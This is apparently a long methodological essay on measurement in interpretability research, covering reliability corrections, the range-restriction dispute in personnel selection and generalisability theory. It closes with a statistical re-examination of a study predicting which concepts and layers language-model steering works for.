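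The diagnostic in this example perfectly separates concepts that steer from concepts that don't, which may be all a practitioner needs, but it's useless for choosing the best of several steerable concepts. To check whether a diagnostic can also rank steerable concepts, a researcher can compute the correlation again without the concepts at the floor, as Billa does for two of the larger models.

### Correcting for unreliable measurement

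Measurement noise also lowers correlations. If a researcher repeated a steering test with different prompts, the effect for each concept would change somewhat, and these random changes blur the relationship with the diagnostic. Psychologists express the amount of noise as reliability, the share of variance in the scores that is not random error. The correction for attenuation estimates the correlation between two noise-free measures:

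r_corrected = r_observed / √(r_xx · r_yy),

where r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the diagnostic and the criterion. If both are 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.625.

To estimate reliability, a researcher can split the prompts in half, score every concept on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, r, estimates the reliability of scores from half the prompts, and the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts it to the reliability for the full set. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses this method to correct the correlation between an information measure and the accuracy of an automated judge. For one of its tasks, peer review, the information measure has a reliability of about 0.66, and correcting for that alone raises an observed correlation by 23%. The paper reports the observed values, reliabilities and sample sizes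 alongside the corrected correlations, so readers can see how much the correction contributes to each result.

The corrected figure can be useful in theoretical work on whether two underlying properties are correlated. A practitioner, however, has to make decisions with the noisy diagnostic. Personnel psychologists therefore usually correct only for noise in the criterion when they estimate how useful a test is. In the example, this gives 0.50 instead of 0.625. To get better predictions, a researcher has to measure the diagnostic more precisely, for instance with more prompts.

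Correcting a correlation for unreliability does not make weak evidence stronger. With eight concepts, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.86. Dividing by 0.64 changes the interval to −0.66 to 1.35, which still includes zero and now includes impossible values above 1. This interval also understates the uncertainty because it treats the reliabilities as known, although they too are estimated from a small sample. If those estimates were 0.25 and 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 1.13.

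*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how such a correction can fail. The paper evaluates scores that assign credit to individual steps in a recorded sequence, called a trajectory. It divided a Spearman correlation by the square root of a reliability estimated from only three replicates. The correction was undefined wherever the estimated reliability was zero or negative, which removed 15 of the 37 trajectories. The procedure then failed to recover a known correlation in a simulation whose plan was fixed in advance. The paper retracted the corrected bound from its abstract and reported the uncorrected estimate.

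Reliability itself depends on the range of concepts. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses the Kelley–Otis formula to adjust for this. With u as the spread in the universe divided by the spread in the validation set, it reads

reliability in the universe = 1 − (1 − reliability in the validation set)/u².

If u is 0.5, a measure with a reliability of 0.95 over clear successes and failures has a reliability of only 0.80 across the universe of concepts. The large differences between concepts in the validation set could therefore mislead a researcher into thinking that noise is negligible.

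### The dispute over corrections in personnel selection

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published an influential summary of how well different selection methods predict job performance. Their figures included corrections for range restriction and for noise in performance ratings. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the range corrections behind many of these figures were much too large. The revised values, which partly reflect newer data, appear alongside the old ones in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023):

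| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but object to the values of u. Calculating u requires the spread of scores among applicants, which studies of current employees don't have. Researchers who combined many studies therefore took an average u from the few that tested applicants and applied it to all. But current employees had usually been hired by another method, such as an interview, so any restriction was indirect and probably small. One European analysis of 120 studies had an average u of 1.61. Its corrections for range and for noisy ratings together raised the validity estimate from 0.29 to 0.62,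 although 78% of the studies tested current employees.

Guessing u from how selective an institution is can be just as misleading. Across 174 American colleges and universities, the actual u for the SAT admission test averaged 1.2. They admitted 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a u of 1.54 if they had selected on the SAT alone. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.40 would give 0.46 with the actual u and 0.56 with the inferred one. When there is no sound basis for estimating u, Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected and accepting a probable underestimate.

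Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that a lack of information about range restriction does not mean that no restriction occurred. They estimate a typical u of about 1.4 for cognitive ability tests and 1.1 for personality tests, which makes a blanket rule against correction hard to justify. They suggest estimating the spread among applicants from national workforce data and reducing it somewhat, because people who apply for the same job tend to be more alike. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, add that the conditions for substantial indirect restriction are more common than Sackett and colleagues suppose, citing several studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer.

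In *A reply to commentaries* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023), the original critics favour correction whenever the necessary information exists. They also show how much the correction can vary for one set of studies, the data on a US government aptitude test behind the old figure of 0.51. Hunter had estimated a u of 1.5. A later reanalysis of the test's technical reports found about 1.3, and allowing for the greater similarity of applicants for the same job lowers this to 1.16. These values would correct an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.55, 0.49 and 0.45 respectively. A newer, similarly large set of studies of the same test gives a u of only 1.06.

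Later evidence mostly supports smaller corrections today. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, analyse 649 validity coefficients for mental ability tests and find that range corrections are now minimal in about 75% of cases. They attribute this to rising education, which has made applicants for the same occupation more alike, so national data overstate how much those applicants vary. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compares current employees with unrestricted applicant samples at two large financial institutions and finds no significant difference in validity. The dispute continues, and several of the critics defended cognitive tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

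### The unknown spread of scores across concepts

No interpretability study appears to have corrected a correlation for range restriction or enhancement. *How to train your model organism* (2026) comes closest. It tests whether properties of models deliberately given a known quirk, such as their score on a general knowledge test, correlate with how easily interpretability tools can find the quirk. The three families of quirks differ sharply in how noticeable they are, so a correlation over all models could come entirely from differences between families. The study therefore subtracts each family's average from both measures before correlating them. The knowledge score still has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with how well the logit lens recovers the quirk.

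Subtracting averages removes one source of inflation in the correlation, but the result still describes only the variation within these three families. It doesn't estimate the correlation across a broader set of quirks, because nobody has measured how much those vary.

Admissions researchers can often do better because they have a list of everyone who applied. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* uses the variances and covariances among all medical school applicants to correct the correlations among those who enrolled. Interpretability researchers have no comparable list of concepts, and they don't even know whether their u is above or below 1, whereas personnel psychologists mostly argue about how far above 1 it is.

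| Observed correlation | u = 0.5 | u = 0.75 | u = 1 | u = 1.5 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The range of u in this table is plausible for a hand-picked set, so an observed correlation of 0.70 could correspond to anything from 0.44 to 0.89. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. A correlation of 0.90 over eight concepts has a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.98, which becomes 0.30 to 0.93 if u is 0.5.

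Researchers could estimate u with much less work than a full validation study, because it depends only on diagnostic scores. They could draw 100 concepts at random from a published list, write prompts for them and compute the diagnostic without steering on any of them. If the scores are roughly normal, this sample would give their standard deviation to within about 15%. The estimate would apply only to that list, and u could be very different for another. In the example of a two-valued diagnostic and a balanced validation set, an observed correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.87 if a quarter of the concepts on the list score high, but to 0.72 if one in 15 does. If the diagnostic is A_lin, the list can't include deception, because deception has no correct next token to score.

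## Generalisability theory: separating the sources of error

Splitting the prompts in half shows how much a score depends on the prompts, but not how much it would change with other concepts, another random seed or another language model as judge. With generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, researchers can estimate these influences separately and use the estimates to plan better measurements. In interpretability, it applies most directly to scores that are averaged over a few test concepts to rank SAEs or steering methods.

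### Universe scores, facets and designs

Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963), who founded the theory, reinterpreted reliability as how well one can generalise from one observation to a universe of observations. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, illustrate this with a person's weight. Nurse Thompson might take a reading at 11 a.m. on the weighing machine in Dr King's office. If the investigator would have accepted another time that day, another machine or another nurse, the ideal number is the average over all acceptable combinations, called the person's universe score. The person is the object of measurement, and the time, the machine and the nurse are facets.

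The investigator's purpose determines what counts as error. For example, someone studying how weight changes from hour to hour wants to keep the differences between times and average out only those between machines and observers. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that there is no universally correct definition of repeating a measurement, so investigators have to choose one that fits how they will use the scores.

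In a comparison of SAEs or steering methods, the methods are the objects of measurement and the concepts are a facet. A method's universe score is its average score over every concept in the target universe. As with the words in Clark's criticism, the concepts are a random facet if the researcher wants to generalise to others like them. Otherwise, they are a fixed facet.

The design is crossed if every method is tested on every concept. It is nested if each method is tested on a different set of concepts, for example because each laboratory chose its own. In a nested design, a method may score well only because its concepts were easy.

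### Variance components for methods crossed with concepts

In a crossed design with one score for each method m on each concept c, the score is

X_mc = μ + (μ_m − μ) + (μ_c − μ) + remainder,

where μ is the overall average, μ_m is the method's universe score and μ_c is the average of all methods on that concept. The variance of the scores splits in the same way:

σ²(X) = σ²_m + σ²_c + σ²_mc,e.

The method variance, σ²_m, measures the real differences between methods, which the researcher wants to detect. The concept variance, σ²_c, reflects that some concepts are harder than others for all methods. The last component combines random error with the interaction between methods and concepts, for instance when one SAE is better on sentiment and another on geography. With only one score for each method on each concept, a researcher can't separate the interaction from the error.

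Suppose a developer averages each method's scores over n concepts and picks the highest average. This is a relative decision. A hard concept lowers all the averages by the same amount, so only the last component can cause a wrong choice. The generalisability coefficient for this decision is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mc,e/n).

If the developer instead asks whether one method reaches a required level, the decision is absolute, and an unusually easy set of concepts could produce the wrong answer. The dependability coefficient therefore includes the concept variance:

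Φ = σ²_m / [σ²_m + (σ²_c + σ²_mc,e)/n].

In a nested design, this lower value applies even to rankings, because the methods no longer share the same easy and hard concepts.

In an invented example, the method variance is 1, the concept variance is 4, and the interaction with error is 8:

| Concepts | Coefficient for ranking methods (Eρ²) | Coefficient for absolute levels (Φ) | Chance that the better of two methods gets the higher average |
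|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 77% |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 85% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 91% |

The last column assumes normal distributions and two methods picked at random. If another team tested the same methods on five new random concepts, the correlation between the two teams' averages would be about 0.38. Testing 200 SAEs instead of 20 would estimate this correlation more precisely but would not raise it. The low coefficient also limits the average's correlation with an independently measured criterion, such as success at removing knowledge, to about 0.62, the square root of 0.38.

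Educational tests often show a similar pattern, with an interaction larger than the differences of interest. In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) analyses a Californian science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as identifying a rock or finding out why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters marked each task. The variance between students was 0.298, while the variance from the interaction between students and tasks was 0.493. The raters contributed almost no variance. With one rater, the assessment would need nine tasks to reach a coefficient of 0.80.

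Brennan also explains why agreement between raters can be misleading. When two raters mark the same single task, a student who happens to be good at that task gets a high mark from both. With the components above, the two sets of marks would correlate at about 0.84, but the coefficient for generalising from one task and one rater to others is only 0.32.

### G studies and D studies

A generalisability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, uses them to predict how well a planned measurement would work.

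For the crossed design of methods and concepts, the G study can use an ordinary analysis of variance. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, set out the calculation. The mean square for methods, MS_m, is the variance of the methods' averages multiplied by the number of concepts. The residual mean square, MS_res, measures the variation that remains after subtracting the averages for methods and concepts. It estimates σ²_mc,e directly, and

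σ²_m = (MS_m − MS_res) / (number of concepts).

With five concepts and mean squares of 13 and 8, the method variance is (13 − 8)/5 = 1, as in the example. The D study uses this value in the formulas above, for any number of concepts.

A larger G study can separate more facets. Suppose the researcher writes several sets of prompts for each concept and finds that the 8 units consist of 5 from the interaction between methods and concepts and 3 from the prompts and other noise. The relative error is then 5/n_c + 3/(n_c · n_p), where n_c is the number of concepts and n_p is the number of prompt sets for each. If there is enough computation for 100 tests of each method, the D study gives these predictions:

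| Concepts | Prompt sets for each concept | Coefficient for ranking methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.93 |

With five concepts, even unlimited prompts could not raise the coefficient above 0.50. A new concept usually takes more work than another prompt for an old one, so a researcher might settle for 20 or 50 concepts. If prompts caused most of the error, adding prompts would be a better use of effort than adding concepts.

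A random seed sets the starting point of training, so the same training recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different SAE. If one seed happens to produce a good SAE, that SAE may score higher on every concept, and averaging over more concepts doesn't remove the advantage. When the object of measurement is the recipe rather than one trained SAE, the relative error has another term, σ²_s/n_s, where σ²_s is the variance between seeds of the same recipe and n_s is the number of seeds.

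*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) recommends crossed G studies with many conditions of each facet. A researcher can use the variance components from a crossed study to predict how a nested design would perform, but a nested study doesn't provide enough information to do the reverse.

### Concepts as the objects of measurement

When a diagnostic is meant to predict which concepts can be steered, the concepts are the objects of measurement. The differences between them, which were a source of error in the comparison of methods, are now what the researcher wants to measure. According to Shavelson and Webb, Jean Cardinet and colleagues used the term "principle of symmetry" for this freedom to treat the same factor as either a source of error or the object of measurement.

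Suppose a researcher steers a model towards each concept, has it respond to a shared set of instructions, and asks several language models to rate the results. The facets are the prompts, the judges and the seeds used to generate the text. If each combination of concept, prompt and judge gets its own seeds, the relative error is

σ²_cp/n_p + σ²_cj/n_j + σ²_cpj/(n_p · n_j) + σ²_e/(n_p · n_j · n_s).

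Here σ²_cp measures how much the order of the concepts changes with the prompt, σ²_cj how much it changes with the judge, and σ²_cpj how much it changes with particular combinations of prompt and judge. The last term is the variation between seeds plus any unexplained error.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates a design of this form. Three language models rate 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs for each combination. The requests take the place of the concepts. Repeated runs with the same model and wording have a median agreement coefficient of 0.93. But when differences between models and wordings also count as error, the coefficient for a single rating is 0.74. Averaging five runs raises it only to 0.78, while averaging four ratings from two models and two wordings raises it to 0.88. These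 values depend on the variances Kishore chose for the simulation, so another set of judges could need a different balance of models, wordings and runs. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) analysed real scores of SAE features and found that evaluation choices accounted for more variance than the SAE architecture.

Range enhancement inflates the coefficient for concepts, as it does other estimates of reliability. Suppose the concepts in the target universe have a variance of 1 and the error variance, after averaging over prompts, judges and seeds, is 0.5. The coefficient is then 1/1.5 = 0.67. If the researcher picks clear successes and clear failures whose universe scores have twice the standard deviation, the variance between concepts is 4 and the coefficient rises to 4/4.5 = 0.89. For similar concepts with half the original standard deviation, it would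 be 0.33. The measurement is equally precise in all three cases, with a standard error of 0.71.

Reporting the standard error alongside the coefficient helps readers judge whether two particular concepts really differ. However, the error may depend on the concept. If a concept doesn't steer at all, every judge may give it a zero with every prompt, so including many such concepts lowers the average error and raises the coefficient further. Readers who care about partly steerable concepts would need the standard error for those alone.

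### Imprecise components and facets that nobody varied

A D study can give a precise-looking recommendation from very uncertain variance components. Kishore's estimate of how much the judging models differ in severity is 0.077, but it is based on only three models and has a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. The estimate for the four wordings is 0.053, with an interval of 0.016 to 0.996.

The invented comparison of methods has the same problem. If the G study used 20 methods and five concepts, the standard error would be about 0.9 for the estimated method variance of 1 and about 3.1 for the estimated concept variance of 4. The estimated method variance would also have about a 12% chance of being negative, although a true variance cannot be. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, which introduces a bias. Bayesian methods rule out negative values in advance, but with few concepts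 their results depend more on the assumptions.

Shavelson and Webb call the instability of these estimates the theory's "Achilles heel". In simulations they review, stable estimates of facet variance required at least eight conditions of each facet. Estimates of the variance between the objects of measurement had large errors unless the study included at least 800 observations in total. A validation study with five concepts, two judges and three seeds falls well short of eight conditions on every facet.

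A facet that the researcher never varied does not appear as error. Suppose each method in the invented example was trained with only one seed, and half of the apparent method variance of 1 comes from seeds. With 100 concepts, the researcher would calculate a coefficient of 0.93. The correct coefficient for the training recipes would be 0.5/1.08 = 0.46, because the other half of the method variance is error. Training each recipe with five seeds would raise this to about 0.74. Nobody could detect the problem from the original data, because a lucky seed and a good recipe have the same effect on the scores.

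A high coefficient also doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Kishore gave the simulated judges a preference for longer texts. Because all the judges shared this preference, it increased the apparent differences between texts instead of the error. The judges' average still correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. The bias showed up only when Kishore compared the gap between the judges' and human ratings with text length. In steering, judges might similarly reward any text that repeats the concept's name, and adding more judges with the same preference would not reveal it.

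### Hand-picked concepts as a fixed facet

The formulas for new concepts assume the tested concepts are a random sample. If a researcher hand-picked them and doesn't assume they resemble other concepts, they are a fixed facet. A method's advantage on these particular concepts is then part of what the study measures, so the interaction between method and concept moves from the error to the universe score.

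If the five concepts in the example are treated as fixed, with one prompt set for each, the universe-score variance becomes 1 + 5/5 = 2 and the remaining error is 3/5 = 0.6. The coefficient is then 2/2.6 = 0.77, twice the 0.38 for random concepts, although the data are the same. Similarly, in Brennan's (1992) example of a writing test with three essay questions and two raters, treating the questions as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can then conclude nothing about other essay questions. Here, 0.77 describes only how stable the ranking of methods would be with new prompts for the same five concepts.

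The opposite mismatch makes results look too uncertain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) calculates 95% intervals that allow for new judges. If the question is only about a fixed panel of judges, these intervals are too wide and contain the true value in 99% to 100% of cases.

Researchers can also raise the coefficient by choosing similar concepts. If all five were contrasts between continents, the interaction with error might fall from 8 to 2, raising the coefficient for random concepts from 0.38 to 0.71. However, the target universe would then include only contrasts between continents. Brennan (2000) warns against the same practice in performance tests, where near-identical tasks increase reliability but reduce validity.

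### When untested concepts are exchangeable with tested ones

The psychologist Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 that test developers almost never sample items at random, but have experts select them. Random sampling would require a way to list or index every possible item. Lakens and colleagues later raised a similar objection.

Shavelson and Webb suggest using the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability when the items in a study weren't randomly sampled. A set of quantities is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution. For concepts, this means that before seeing any results, a researcher has no reason to expect the tested ones to behave differently from the untested ones. If so, it's reasonable to treat the concepts as a random facet even though nobody drew them at random.

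It is sometimes fair to assume that the tested concepts are exchangeable with the untested ones. Suppose a researcher writes rules for constructing concepts, such as requiring two opposite answers of one token each, and produces 60 that meet them. If the researcher has tried none of them before and picks 30 to test without regard to how easy they seem, those 30 are probably exchangeable with the rest. A colleague could check this by adding concepts under the same rules without knowing the results. The assumption would be wrong if the new concepts had a clearly different average or a much larger interaction with the methods.

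Exchangeability fails when the researcher knows of a difference between the tested and untested concepts and expects it to affect the scores. If the researcher dropped concepts that didn't steer in a pilot experiment, the untested ones will probably steer less well than those that remain. Deception also differs from "Europe versus Asia" in ways that are known before any test, such as having no single correct next token.

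A compromise is to assume exchangeability only within each kind of concept. Lee and Harris describe this design for school tests, where the content categories are fixed and the questions within each category are random. An interpretability researcher could test every method on 30 places, 30 writing styles and 30 kinds of harmful request. This gives a separate coefficient for each category and an estimate of how strongly the methods' universe scores correlate between categories. If the correlation between places and harmful requests were 0.9, the easier tests on places would be a good guide to the safety-critical tests on harmful requests. If it were 0.2, a developer would have to test on harmful requests directly.

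The estimate requires several concepts in each category. A study whose only safety-critical concept is deception can check whether the methods that do well on places also do well on deception, but it can't estimate how much the ranking of methods would change if deception were replaced with flattery or sabotage.

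## A single study re-examined: predicting where steering works

Practitioners who want to steer a model usually try out layers one by one or default to the middle one. Billa wants to replace this with a score that predicts whether steering will work for a concept, and at which layer. The paper lists each concept's score and steering effect for one model, Gemma-2-2B, so readers can check the data behind its high correlations.

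### The score and the steering test

Written as a formula, the share of a concept's N prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first at layer ℓ is

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxᵥ (W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾))ᵥ = tᵢ].

Here h_ℓ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the activation for prompt i, and tᵢ is the correct token. The model's output step consists of a rescaling, LayerNorm, and a matrix, W_U. The bracket equals 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise.

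ΔP, the rise in the probability of a target word, measures how well steering works. Billa picks one answer as the target, builds a difference-of-means vector towards it, and adds this vector while the model processes prompts that have other answers. For "Europe versus Asia" on Gemma-2-2B, the right continent ranks first for 41% of the prompts at the best layer, and the most effective steering raises the target's probability by 0.198.

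This test is easier than the situation a practitioner faces in two ways. The prompts with other answers help build the vector and are also used to test it. The criterion is the largest ΔP at any layer, which can be found only by steering at every layer. For the five concepts on which Billa compares layers in detail, the second point matters little if the final layer is excluded, because steering at the layer with the highest A_lin then achieves at least 99.6% of the largest effect. If the final layer is included, it has the highest A_lin for geography, and steering there achieves 0.1% of the largest effect.

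The logit lens is preferable to a trained probe here because the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict where steering worked. A logistic regression probe classified the activations with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering did nothing. For a family of prompts about sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. In another demonstration, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". In both models tested, this changed the completions at the layer with the highest A_lin but had no effect at the middle layer.

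These results concern the choice of layer for a given concept. Different data provide the evidence on whether A_lin can also predict which concepts can be steered.

### Five varied families and 25 standardised ones

Billa started with five "core" families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. They differ in format, the number of possible answers and how many prompts share the target answer. The arithmetic vector towards "9" averages over 74 target prompts, while the analogy vector towards "dark" averages over three. Across varied families like these, A_lin had a Spearman correlation of only 0.18 with the steering effect (p = 0.54).

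Billa attributes the low value to differences in task structure, and built 25 controlled families to remove them. A typical family has two one-token answers with 22 items each, and every item appears in four templates, which gives 176 prompts. One family, "edible versus inedible", has no steering result. The analysis covers 24 families on Gemma-2-2B and 23 on each of the other four models. Across these families, the correlation between peak A_lin and the largest ΔP is 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

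Billa presents the correlation of 0.18 as a comparison of the five core families, but with five families and no ties, Spearman's ρ can only be a multiple of 0.1. A correlation of 0.18 has a p-value of 0.54 if there are about 14 families, but Billa doesn't say which others were included. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of about −0.39 to 0.65 for 14 families. The diagnostic might therefore be useless or moderately good across varied families, but it is unlikely to be as good there as across the controlled ones.

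The paper's table of correlations also has a row for "all families", with values of 0.86 to 0.93, as high as for the controlled families alone. This row doesn't test whether A_lin works across varied families, so the 0.18 remains the study's only evidence on that. On Gemma-2-2B, 24 of the row's 27 families are the controlled ones and only three are core families. Three additions can barely change the correlation, particularly if they steer well and score high, as arithmetic and geography do. Arithmetic has more than twice geography's A_lin (0.698 and 0.292) but half its steering effect (0.118 and 0.240), so the diagnostic ranks these two in the wrong order. Both still steer better than most controlled families, which keeps the overall correlation high.

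### The 24 families on Gemma-2-2B

The intervals, subsets and error rates below were recalculated from the published list of families and do not appear in Billa's paper. The rounded values in the list give a Spearman correlation of 0.855, in line with the reported 0.86. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.94. The formula is meant for Pearson's r, and a common adjustment for ranks lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.65. With either interval, the correlation is clearly not due to chance if the families are treated as a random sample of families of this type.

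But half of the families hardly steer at all. Twelve have a peak A_lin of 0.074 or less, and steering raises the target's probability by at most 0.024 in any of them. The other twelve are the ones for which a practitioner would consider steering:

| Family | Peak A_lin | Largest rise in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| mammal / bird | 0.415 | 0.132 |
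| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| sweet / sour | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| singular / plural | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| day / night | 0.131 | 0.064 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| hot / cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |

Among these twelve, the correlation is 0.52, with an interval of about −0.1 to 0.85. Billa reports the same 0.52 and acknowledges that the full correlation includes a floor effect. If the steering effects were shuffled at random within the top twelve families and within the bottom twelve, the correlation over all 24 would still average 0.67. Much of the 0.86 therefore comes from the difference between the two halves. Part of the rest comes from the order within the bottom half, where the correlation is 0.74. That order has no practical value, because nobody needs to know which of two concepts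 will steer by 0.002 and which by 0.008.

The narrower range of scores among the top twelve families explains only a small part of the drop in correlation. Pearson's r is 0.78 over all 24 families and 0.58 over the top twelve. The standard deviation of A_lin is only 1.12 times as large in the full set, so Thorndike's correction for restricted range raises 0.58 to just 0.62. The correction falls short of 0.78 because it assumes equal scatter, whereas the steering effects of the high-scoring families are spread much more widely.

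That spread limits how precisely A_lin can predict the effect of steering on a new concept. A straight line fitted to the top twelve families predicts a rise of 0.09 for a new family with a score of 0.28, their average. The 95% prediction interval runs from −0.05 to 0.22, which covers every effect in the table.

Two families account for much of the disagreement. "Plant versus animal" has the second-highest score but steers weakly, and "even versus odd" has the sixth-highest and hardly steers. Leaving out any one of the twelve families gives correlations from 0.44 to 0.64, while leaving out both of these gives 0.78 among the remaining ten. Reporting 0.78 as the diagnostic's real performance would be wrong, because these two families would most disappoint a practitioner who trusted the score.

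However, a second check might have caught one of them in advance. Billa applies the model's output step to the steering vector to see which words the vector promotes most. The target word ranks first for "solid versus liquid" and "metal versus wood", but around 15,000th for "even versus odd". Someone who ran this check before steering could have excluded that family without knowing the result, which would raise the correlation among the others to 0.61. The paper doesn't give this rank for "plant versus animal".

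### How often the go/no-go rule is right

Billa's rule predicts that steering will fail when peak A_lin is below 0.05 and will probably succeed when it is above 0.1. On Gemma-2-2B, the predictions of failure are correct for all eight families that score below 0.05, none of which has an effect above 0.008. With only eight families, the error rate could still be as high as 31%, but these results give no evidence against the rule.

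The prediction of success is hard to test because the paper sets no minimum effect size for success. In one of its analyses, a family counts as "steerable" if its A_lin exceeds 0.1, which makes the rule correct by definition. If success instead requires a minimum rise in ΔP, steering works for 10 of the 12 approved families at a minimum of 0.02, seven at 0.05, and five at 0.10. At 0.05, the failure rate is 42% (95% interval 15% to 72%). The diagnostic's approval is therefore a reason to try steering, but it can't reliably replace a test.

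The family "dangerous versus safe" comes closest to a safety topic. It has an A_lin of zero and a steering effect of 0.001, so the diagnostic correctly predicts that steering won't work. This is weak support for using A_lin on safety-critical concepts, because it adds one more point to the cluster near zero and doesn't show whether a high score on such a concept would predict success.

The zero for "dangerous versus safe" could also come from the prompts, even if the model represents danger. A sentence about a dangerous object can have many sensible continuations, but only one counts toward A_lin. Billa finds that A_lin closely follows the model's own accuracy. In the core families, it is between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answers correctly, and between 0 and 0.17 on those it gets wrong. Badly worded prompts might therefore cause a family both to score low on the diagnostic and to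 steer poorly. Writing new prompts for "dangerous versus safe" and checking whether its score changes would test this.

### Where the text and the tables disagree

The paper discusses two families, gender ("he versus she") and parity ("even versus odd"), in which steering fails despite a moderate A_lin. The text reports a steering effect of 0.012 for gender and attributes it to the high starting probability of "she", about 0.4, which leaves little room for improvement. But the list of families reports an effect of 0.151 for gender, one of the largest in the set.

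Replacing 0.151 with 0.012 lowers the correlation over all 24 families from 0.86 to 0.77 and the correlation among the top twelve from 0.52 to 0.14. One changed value can therefore remove most of a correlation over twelve concepts. Only 0.151, the value in the list, reproduces the published correlations, so Billa presumably used it, and the 0.012 may come from an earlier version or another setting. In that case, the text explains a failure that did not occur and does not explain why "plant versus animal" fails.

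Other discrepancies are smaller. The effect for parity is 0.003 in the text and 0.006 in the list, which doesn't change any conclusion. Parity's A_lin is 0.02 in the introduction, as an example of a low score that correctly predicts failure, but 0.27 in the discussion, as an example of a moderate score that doesn't predict failure. These values could come from different models, but the introduction doesn't name one. The effects for the core families also vary between tables, with arithmetic at 0.118, 0.130 or 0.239. Different settings could explain this too, but readers can't tell which value is comparable with those for the controlled families.

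### The reply from larger models

Billa answers the worry about the floor effect by pointing to larger models, where the correlation survives without the low-scoring families:

| Model | Families with A_lin above 0.1 | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 9 | 0.50 | −0.25 to 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 0.52 | −0.07 to 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 0.93 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
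| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.86 | 0.59 to 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.56 to 0.95 |

With a lower cut-off of 0.05, the values are 0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports a range of 0.83 to 0.93 for the larger models, but the 0.93 comes from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the five.

This is the best evidence in the study that A_lin can rank concepts that do steer. On three of the five models, even the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, which a floor effect at zero can't explain. The weak results on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B could be partly due to chance, because their intervals overlap those of the other models. But the paper lists individual families only for Gemma-2-2B, so readers can't check whether a few families dominate the correlation on Llama-3.1-8B, or whether "plant versus animal" still fails there.

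The five models also provide less independent evidence than five studies would. Nearly the same families appear in each model, so a peculiarity of "Europe versus Asia" can count five times in the correlation.

### What standardised families gain and lose

The case for controlled families is that ΔP isn't comparable across the varied ones. A vector that averages over three target prompts is noisier than one that averages over 74. A target that competes with many other answers may be harder to promote than one with a single competitor. If such differences determine how well the core families steer, a low correlation is weak evidence about A_lin. Making the families alike lets Billa test whether concepts steer better when the model's own output step can already decode them, and in these families they do. This is the right design for understanding why steering works.

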